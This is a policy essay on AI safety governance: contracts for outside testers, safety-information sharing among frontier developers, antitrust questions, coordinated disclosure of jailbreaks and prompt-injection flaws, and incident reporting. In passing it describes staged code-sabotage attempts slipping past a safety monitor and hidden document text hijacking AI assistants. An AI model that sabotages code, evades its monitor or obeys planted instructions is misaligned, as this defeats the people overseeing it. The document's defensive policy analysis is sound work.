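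Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that same month, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. OpenAI said its use was normal in the industry. Safety tests need their own contract partly so that they can continue during this kind of commercial dispute.

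According to Mint, The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Rai (2026) stressed in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that they hadn't completed it. The ban on keeping data would ease fears of distillation. It would also make a disputed result hard to defend, unless the tested company kept the transcripts and agreed to show them to a referee.

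### Whether a tester can be independent

A developer that controls access can influence a tester without censoring its findings. It can choose a friendly tester, steer the work towards safe questions, or decline to invite a harsh critic back. METR's own account supports this worry. In its early 2026 review, METR offered companies a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without any public announcement. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies influenced this offer and made it slower to contest redactions. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims.

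Separate funding removes one source of pressure on outside testers. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR discloses that it accepts access and free use of models, but no payment for assessing risks. It still felt pressure to be accommodating, so money can't be the only source of pressure.

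Publication rights let a tester report what it finds, but don't help with questions it never had permission to investigate. A tester can partly make up for this by publishing a list of what it asked to see and what the developer refused. Being able to resign publicly also gives it some power, because a developer that wants a respected tester's approval will want to avoid a public resignation. METR gave up much of this power when it offered the silent exit.

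A legal right of access would directly address outside testers' dependence on developers. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power, in certain circumstances, to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code. The article would be a useful template for American law, but inspectors also need enough technical skill to know what to ask for. Until governments employ more people with that skill, they will probably have to borrow experts from METR or Apollo.

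### Marking up a testing contract

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches at least 95% of a model's attempts to sabotage code. It hires a testing firm to check this and sends the firm a contract with eight clauses.

| Draft clause | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tester may query the model and the monitor through the developer's service. | The version on the service may differ from the one staff use | Add access to the internal version and its logs |
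| 2. Testing lasts 15 working days from signature. | Delays in setting up use the time | Count from the day access works |
| 3. Confidential information means all non-public information that the tester obtains or produces. | The tester's own results become confidential | Delete "or produces", and state that results are not confidential |
| 4. The tester must delete all confidential information within seven days. | The tester can't defend a disputed finding | Keep encrypted transcripts for two years |
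| 5. The tester may freely publish its conclusions, but no confidential information. | Clause 3 cancels most of this freedom | Give the developer ten days to request cuts, after which the tester may publish |
| 6. The developer may remove confidential information, and the tester may not discuss the removals. | Readers can't tell whether a cut was fair | Limit cuts to listed categories, and let the tester describe and criticise them |
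| 7. The tester may not work for a competitor for a year. | A small firm may be unable to accept | Apply this for three months, only to the individuals who saw secrets |
| 8. The tester must report serious dangers only to the developer. | Nobody else can act if the developer doesn't | Allow a report to a named authority after 48 hours |

The firm stages 200 sabotage attempts, and the monitor catches 164 (82%). Allowing for chance, the true rate for attempts like these is probably between 76% and 87%, so the developer's claim is wrong.

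Clause 3 would suppress this result because the firm produced the 82% figure during the test and nobody has published it, which makes it confidential. A hurried lawyer might miss this, because clause 5, where they might look for a veto, promises free publication. The firm could say that it had "identified areas for improvement", but that would be true of almost any monitor, and clause 6 would stop the firm from explaining why its report contained no numbers.

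With clause 3 corrected, the firm can publish the score but withhold the coding tricks that got past the monitor until the developer has blocked them. The developer may object that rivals will use the bad result in their advertising, but it can respond by repairing the monitor and paying for a second test under the same contract.

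## Sharing safety information with competitors

A flaw in one company's model often exists in its rivals' models too, because developers use similar training methods and safeguards. The company that finds the flaw can warn the others privately, without showing attackers how to exploit it. The regular exchange of such warnings between rivals is called information sharing, and it is usually voluntary.

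### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for these warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after their experts and lawyers had worked on its scope for about a year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum practised by alerting researchers at the other companies to material that members were publishing anyway, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found.

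The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column is an estimate of what a company reveals about itself by sharing each one.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What the sender reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, poisoned training data | That its own safeguards failed |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Little, except that someone targeted it |
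| Capabilities of concern | Skills that could help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, or let a model act on its own | How far its research has got |

The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in members' own systems, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, doing safety research, writing internal safety rules, and training models to be safer.

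Safety training is probably the hardest use of shared information to police. A member may turn a jailbreak shared by a rival into hundreds of practice examples that teach its own model to refuse. If the examples also make the model better at chemistry, other members are unlikely to find out.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public descriptions of these systems, it doesn't explain who checks a message before it goes out, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

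The Frontier Model Forum's public accounts of information-sharing among its members are vague about results. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and hacking prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

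Neither account reports how many warnings members shared, how quickly recipients acted on them, or how often a member refused to share something. The same description could fit six companies that exchanged three jailbreaks in a year or three hundred. The Forum could publish quarterly totals without helping any attacker.

### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who were copying their models in breach of their terms of service.

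A company can easily miss this kind of copying if it sees only its own traffic. Suppose three developers each investigate any group of accounts that sends more than a million similar questions in a month. A copier can send 900,000 to each developer and collect 2.7 million answers without triggering an investigation. If the developers compared network addresses and hashes of the questions, they could notice the common source without showing one another what customers had written.

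The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, described much more limited cooperation to a House subcommittee in June. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he also told Congress that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's if the companies were comparing signs of copying but not planning a joint response.

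Sharing information about distillation attracted the most attention, which isn't surprising. Catching a copier protects the business of the company that shares the information, and being copied is hardly embarrassing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recommended measures, such as sharing information about attackers, that also help against other threats. She added that companies mustn't use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand risks.

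### Why a company might stay silent

A company may keep quiet about a flaw even if a warning would help everyone. Rivals who receive a warning about a new hacking skill learn that the skill is achievable. The warning also creates a record, which a victim's lawyer could later use to show when the company knew of the danger. If the flaw is embarrassing, any recipient might leak it. A company can also free ride, benefiting from others' warnings without ever sending its own.

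Suppose that companies A and B have each found a different flaw that affects both of them. The company that receives a warning gains 4 points because it can repair its model. The sender gains 1 point because a scandal at its rival would hurt the whole industry, but loses 3 because the rival can use the news to discredit it. Sending a warning therefore leaves the sender 2 points worse off. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

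| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more points by withholding than by sharing, and the same is true for B. If both act in their own interest, they withhold and get nothing, although they would have had 2 points each if both had shared.

An effective limit on how recipients use warnings can make sharing worthwhile. If they may use a warning only for repairs, and the sender trusts them enough to expect a loss of 0.5 instead of 3, the sender gains half a point by sharing it. Each company then does better by sharing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 4.5 points. The Forum's list of permitted uses could have this effect, but only if members believe someone would notice a breach.

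Reciprocity can also make sharing worthwhile, even without a limit on use. Suppose the companies exchange warnings every month, there is always a 90% chance of another month, and the exchange ends for good if either catches the other withholding. Sharing every month then earns a company an average total of 20 points, while a company that withholds and is immediately caught gets only 4.

A company with nothing to report looks just like one that is hiding something. In this example, a company benefits from withholding if the other company has less than about an 11% chance of noticing each month. With a 5% chance, withholding every month is worth about 28 points.

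A larger group makes free riding easier, because a silent member still receives warnings from all the others. The Forum could require contributions, but companies might then send trivial warnings to meet the quota, and Meserole already wants sharing to focus on "signal rather than volume". A strict quota would also exclude a small developer that finds few flaws but needs the warnings. It would be better to audit a sample of each member's internal flaw reports and ask the member to explain any serious flaw it didn't share.

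The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if warning rivals triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That is a good reason not to penalise companies for warning rivals, but it doesn't justify excusing a company from reporting an event it would have had to report anyway.

### What rivals may tell one another

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification, and judge others by weighing their effects on competition.

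Sharing technical threat data usually raises little antitrust concern. A company that learns about a jailbreak can fix its model and still compete just as hard on price and quality. If it learns a rival's future prices or costs, it has less reason to compete. Release dates and the pace of development are also sensitive. Any company can delay its own model for safety, but if two companies agree to delay, customers wait longer for both models and neither company risks losing them to the other.

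Companies were nervous about sharing even ordinary cybersecurity information until April 2014, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as an attack's signature or a defensive measure, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished such information from information about prices, output, customers or business plans.

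The statement described how two federal agencies would use their powers, but it didn't prevent states or private companies from suing. Congress added firmer protection in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That law covers traditional cybersecurity, so it wouldn't clearly protect a warning that a model can help design a pathogen.

In late 2024 the DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket. CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the agencies that unclear rules hurt small companies most, since an investigation can be ruinously expensive even if the company did nothing wrong. The firm invests in such companies, but its point about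 costs is sound.

### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill lists six kinds of risk, including weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

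For these risks, the bill would protect companies that share information or help one another. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's development or release if the companies first notify the DOJ in writing, though they wouldn't need its approval.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose it had was insubstantial. A recipient would also need internal controls on how it used the information. The government could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

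The bill excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information from its protection for information sharing. It doesn't repeat these exclusions for agreements to delay a model. The main protections against abuse of those agreements are the notice, the test of purpose and the court's power to intervene. Because the notice would be exempt from public records requests, several companies could agree to delay a model without the public learning of it, and only the DOJ would be in a position to object. Congress could require the DOJ to publish a short summary once the delay ends.

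Banks and Schiff had already filed a similar text, which appears in the Congressional Record, as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July. The amendment would have protected exchanges of information aimed at coordinating a delay. The separate bill, introduced ten days later, also explicitly protects agreements to delay.

Reports differ on what happened to the antitrust exemption. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited someone familiar with the matter as saying that it was now part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, wording that suggests they had since lost it.

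Congress still hadn't passed the defence bill in late November, though lawmakers hoped to do so by the end of the year. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* discusses the AI measures lawmakers wanted to add but doesn't mention the exemption. The exemption wasn't law at that point and seemed unlikely to pass.

### Whether companies need an exemption

AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow one, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

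Most antitrust officials who have commented are sceptical of an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing law deals with dangerous products and sees no reason to exempt AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said that anyone from a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

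Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, argue that uncertainty about the law deters useful collaboration. A researcher who finds a flaw may need to call a rival the same day, but company lawyers can't quickly tell her whether this is legally safe, and formal advice from the DOJ or FTC often takes months. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that most of the harm is invisible because it comes from projects that companies never start. It cites the example of the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only released models.

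The argument is strongest for coordinated delays. If two American companies have equally capable models, someone copying them needs access to only one, so a cautious release by one company achieves little unless the other is cautious too. Schnabel and Crane point out that an agreement to delay releases could count as an illegal restriction of output. They also say that courts give little weight to public safety as a justification for restricting competition.

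Their evidence that antitrust law explains the lack of ordinary sharing is weaker. It comes mostly from the companies, which would benefit from an exemption, and from private remarks by their employees. The Just Security article also discloses that both authors developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Companies have other reasons to stay silent, as the payoff table shows, and blaming legal advice is more comfortable than saying they didn't want to help a rival.

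The agencies could easily test this by issuing a statement on AI threat data like the one from 2014. If sharing barely increased, the lawyers probably weren't the main obstacle. Kanter is convincing about jailbreaks and attack signatures, where companies need clearer guidance more than a new law. A joint delay is different, because guidance can't protect the companies from private lawsuits. But a joint delay is also the agreement most likely to hurt customers, so Congress should require the DOJ's approval within a few days instead of just notice.

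*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission to warn one another about jailbreaks. Companies that want only to share such warnings would do better to ask for that permission separately.

### The Standards Authority and who gets left out

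Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. The body would reportedly set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The reports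 don't specify how the body would enforce its standards.

The comparison with FINRA does not hold for enforcement. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. A voluntary body run by three companies could expel a member for breaking the rules, but that member could keep selling its models.

These groups also exclude most of the companies that their decisions affect. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI doesn't belong either. Meta, which is a member, has published model weights, but developers such as Mistral and Z.ai, which rely much more on open release, aren't members. If large customers began to demand an auditor certified by the Standards Authority, a small developer would have to pay for one without having had a say in the standards.

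A sharing group has reasons to stay small. Every new member could leak a working jailbreak, and a project that discusses all its repairs in public can't keep a particular repair secret. The Forum says its narrow scope lets it bring together the people who build the defences. It also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

The Forum could give outsiders the defensive part of a warning without the jailbreak. For example, it could distribute a filter that recognises the attack, or describe the weakness in general terms and explain how to train against it. Open-weight developers could use this advice in their next model. Wider access also reduces legal risk, since a group of large companies may attract an antitrust complaint if it denies smaller rivals something they need to compete.

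### Six messages to a rival

Suppose the safety staff at one developer have drafted six messages to their counterparts at another. These ratings are only estimates, because courts decide antitrust cases on their particular facts.

| Message | Rating today | Reason | Under the Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This jailbreak gets past our safeguards and probably yours. Here is our fix." | Safe | It is technical and leaves both companies free to compete | Protected |
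| "These network addresses and hashed questions come from accounts that seem to be copying our model for a Chinese developer." | Safe | It identifies a threat without revealing prices or ordinary customers | Protected if the copying seriously threatens national security |
| "Our unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid. Yours may be able to as well." | Doubtful | It warns of a danger but also reveals an unreleased product's abilities | Probably protected |
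| "Let's both close every account that belongs to this reseller." | Doubtful | A joint refusal to serve a customer may be an illegal boycott | Not protected as information sharing; perhaps protected as a limit on use, after notice to the DOJ |
| "We'll delay our launch until March if you delay yours." | Dangerous | It proposes that competitors jointly restrict output | Protected after notice, if the companies can prove their purpose |
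| "Safety testing has raised our costs by 8%, so our prices will go up in January." | Dangerous | It reveals costs and future prices | Not protected |

The power grid warning is safer if the sender shares only the test, without mentioning its own model. The rival can then run the test without learning what the sender is about to release. In the reseller case, the staff should send the other company the evidence of abuse and let it decide alone whether to close the accounts.

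A public statement may carry less risk than a private proposal to delay, but it isn't automatically safe. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival accepted such an offer, a court might treat that as an agreement.

Staff should keep sales and product managers out of the exchange and limit it to safety. Lawyers would approve a jailbreak warning on its own, but adding a question about the recipient's launch date could make the message evidence for a plaintiff.

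## Reporting flaws found by outsiders

Academics, hobbyists and customers also find flaws in AI models, usually without a testing contract or membership in a sharing group. Software companies handle reports from such people through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes it after an agreed period.

The finder sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report within a few days, checks it and prepares a fix. The two sides agree on a publication date, usually no more than 90 days away, because without a deadline the company would have little reason to hurry. The company releases the fix, and the finder publishes. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and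 arrange a common date.

### Where AI differs

A flaw in one AI model often affects other developers' models, but developers rarely pass reports on to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

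The flaw may also have no complete repair. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and retraining it or adding a filter usually makes an attack rarer without making it impossible. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 2%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. So the developer also has to block accounts that keep trying, and should tell the finder the new success rate instead of just calling the flaw fixed.

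Many AI flaws concern harmful behaviour, which security teams may not consider their job. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies covered AI flaws, they accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model through its answers) 90% of the time, but harmful output only 45% of the time and jailbreaks 27%. Yet most of the 320 public incidents they examined concerned harmful content. The acceptance rates measure only what companies promise to consider, and a company may still repair a jailbreak that its policy excludes.

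Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to fix because they remain in every downloaded copy. The developer can release a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. Models that other people have built from the old weights may have the same flaw, and the developer may not know who made them.

### A safe harbour for testers

Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so researchers who look for flaws can get into trouble. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers. Its evidence comes from the team's own experience and informal discussions, so it doesn't show how often accounts are suspended or how many people never start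 testing because they fear suspension.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two kinds of safe harbour, or protection for people who test in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers under US hacking or copyright law for tests that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

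Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. This works for lawsuits but helps less when a developer has to decide today whether an account asking about pathogens belongs to a biologist. For such decisions, they suggested letting universities and non-profits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. However, a developer might choose to work only with institutions friendly to it.

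They also insisted that the developer shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, but Anthropic's policy still leaves that decision to Anthropic. A company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't charge good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law. But the department's commitment doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

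Developers have adopted the proposal slowly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a chatbot built on another company's model may need a safe harbour from both companies.

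### FLARE-AI

Many of the same researchers then worked on how reports should reach developers. Hundreds of testers tried out a disclosure procedure at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where an independent panel settled disputes. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others set out what outside reporting would need, including standard reports, legal protection, and relays to carry reports to everyone in the supply chain.

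*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced an open-source reporting system based on this work. The paper first compared 12 existing channels, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and only two asked whether the flaw was already public, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to repair first.

FLARE-AI requires six basic items, including the affected system, a description of the flaw, and its likely effects. A good report adds the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often they work, and any plans to publish. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version as well as its name, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface, or another company's product.

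The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The reporter chooses the report's recipients from a list that FLARE-AI suggests. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. Sending a report to more recipients increases the risk of a leak, so FLARE-AI gives developers the full technical details but gives incident databases only the public information.

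Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum. Helping to design a reporting form doesn't commit an organisation to responding to the reports, however. When they announced FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

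### What the main developers accept

Until a shared system works, people who find flaws have to report them through each company's own channels. The table draws on the companies' policies and the two studies by Longpre and colleagues.

| Channel | Accepts | Legal protection | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Technical flaws in its websites and apps; excludes adversarial tests of its models | No legal action if Anthropic alone judges that the finder acted in good faith | After written notice from Anthropic |
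| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks that work on a wide range of biological questions; by application | Not stated | Only with consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls; excludes jailbreaks | Not stated at launch; OpenAI's 2024 safe harbour included academic safety research | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that defeat a set of biosafety questions; by application | Not stated | Participants sign an NDA |
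| Google, AI flaws | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines; harmful content goes to other channels | In 2024, at most for security research | Possible; the form asks about earlier disclosure |

Anthropic and OpenAI pay well for the jailbreaks they most want to hear about, but both require the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each jailbreak, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 in July. A participant in Anthropic's programme who discovers that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent to warn the rival. Anthropic promises in its security policy never to restrict such warnings, and it should make the same promise to participants in the paid programme.

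People can email Anthropic about jailbreaks without joining the programme, but it isn't clear that the safe harbour covers the testing that found them. The security policy also has no deadline after which a finder may publish without Anthropic's agreement.

OpenAI's safety programme, which opened to the public in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, even though it could do great harm if a criminal tried it on thousands of people.

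### When AI finds the flaws

AI developers also find flaws in other people's software, often faster than anyone can repair them. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, though other causes may have contributed.

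Somebody has to check each report, and much widely used software depends on volunteers to do it. Until May 2026, when it moved its security reporting to a new programme, Anthropic protected its own staff from poor reports by requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and reserving the right to close theoretical or mistaken reports written by AI.

Developers can reduce the pressure by staggering disclosure. They can give the model to people who maintain important software before releasing it widely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also send reports at a rate the maintainers can handle. Suppose a project can repair ten flaws a month, and a developer reports 60 on the same day with a 90-day deadline. The project will have repaired only 30 when the developer publishes all 60. If the developer sends ten a month, starting with the most dangerous, the project can repair each batch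 before its deadline. But it won't hear about the last ten for five months, and an attacker may find them first. The developer should at least tell the project at the start how many flaws are waiting, so it can look for help.

A developer can also publish the technical details some time after the repair. This delay is less useful than it used to be, because AI models can work out an attack from the repair itself.

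On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to organise this work that President Trump had ordered in June. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it together. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said it would stop organisations from duplicating effort on the same flaws, confirm that the flaws were real, and have industry and government engineers decide which to fix first.

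Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA launched Gold Eagle's software in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software takes in reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC receives FLARE-AI reports through the same platform. Gold Eagle is designed for software flaws, so a report about a model's harmful answers probably doesn't belong there.

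Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the arrangement handles liability and confidentiality. A store of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, criticised Trump's order for not explaining how flaws found by AI would reach defenders. This is slightly unfair, since the order called for coordinated distribution of repairs, though it left the method to the agencies. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Even if Gold Eagle never wrote a repair itself, it would save maintainers time by removing duplicates and false reports.

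### Six affected models

Suppose an academic discovers that hidden text in a document can hijack AI assistants that read it. The weakness affects four hosted models and two open-weight ones. She should avoid any reward programme whose non-disclosure agreement would stop her from warning the other developers.

| Day | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stop testing once the evidence is sufficient. Record versions and success rates, encrypt the file, and publish a hash of it to prove priority. |
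| 1 | Report to all six developers and CERT/CC. Propose a public warning on day 45 and technical details on day 90. |
| 4 | Contact anyone who hasn't acknowledged the report, and ask CERT/CC to find another contact there. |
| 7 | Agree on the dates, and on what would end the embargo early, such as evidence of real attacks. |
| 14 | Retest the hosted models, whose developers can add filters without waiting for users. |
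| 30 | The open-weight developers release repaired models, and send a filter to cloud companies that run the old ones. |
| 45 | Publish a warning that names the affected versions and explains how to update them, without the method. |
| 75 | Retest all six models, and ask cloud companies how many customers still use old copies. |
| 90 | Publish the paper, leaving out working attack text if many old copies are still in use. |

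If one developer doesn't answer, the academic should keep to the dates. Otherwise, the slowest company could keep the other five companies' users uninformed.

The main argument for a short embargo is that someone else may find the weakness. Developers that host their own models can act within days, and businesses running open-weight models can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of. A long embargo, however, gives those businesses time to replace their copies before attackers learn the method.

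Suppose the repaired models come out on day 30, and half the remaining old copies disappear every 30 days after that. Suppose also ten other groups could each find the weakness independently, at an average rate of once every five years.

| Day of full publication | Old copies still in use | Chance that another group has found it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 71% | 22% |
| 90 | 25% | 39% |
| 180 | 3% | 63% |

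In this invented example, waiting from day 45 to day 90 to publish the technical details removes 46% of the original copies and adds 17 percentage points to the chance of rediscovery. Waiting another 90 days removes only a further 22% of the original copies and adds 24 points. With these figures, 90 days is a sensible limit for the technical details. The warning should come earlier because it gives people a reason to update.

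The case for waiting would be weaker if the flaw made models give dangerous answers, because people who wanted those answers would deliberately keep the old open-weight copies, and could often retrain them to stop refusing anyway. The embargo would then need to last only until the four developers of hosted models had fixed the flaw.

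## Reporting incidents

A flaw becomes part of an incident once it causes or nearly causes harm, and the developer may then have to tell the government. Incident reporting means notifying a designated body that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents, and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. Reports can help developers prevent a repeat, notice new risks and learn whether a safeguard works. They can also help insurers set prices.

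### From detection to shared lessons

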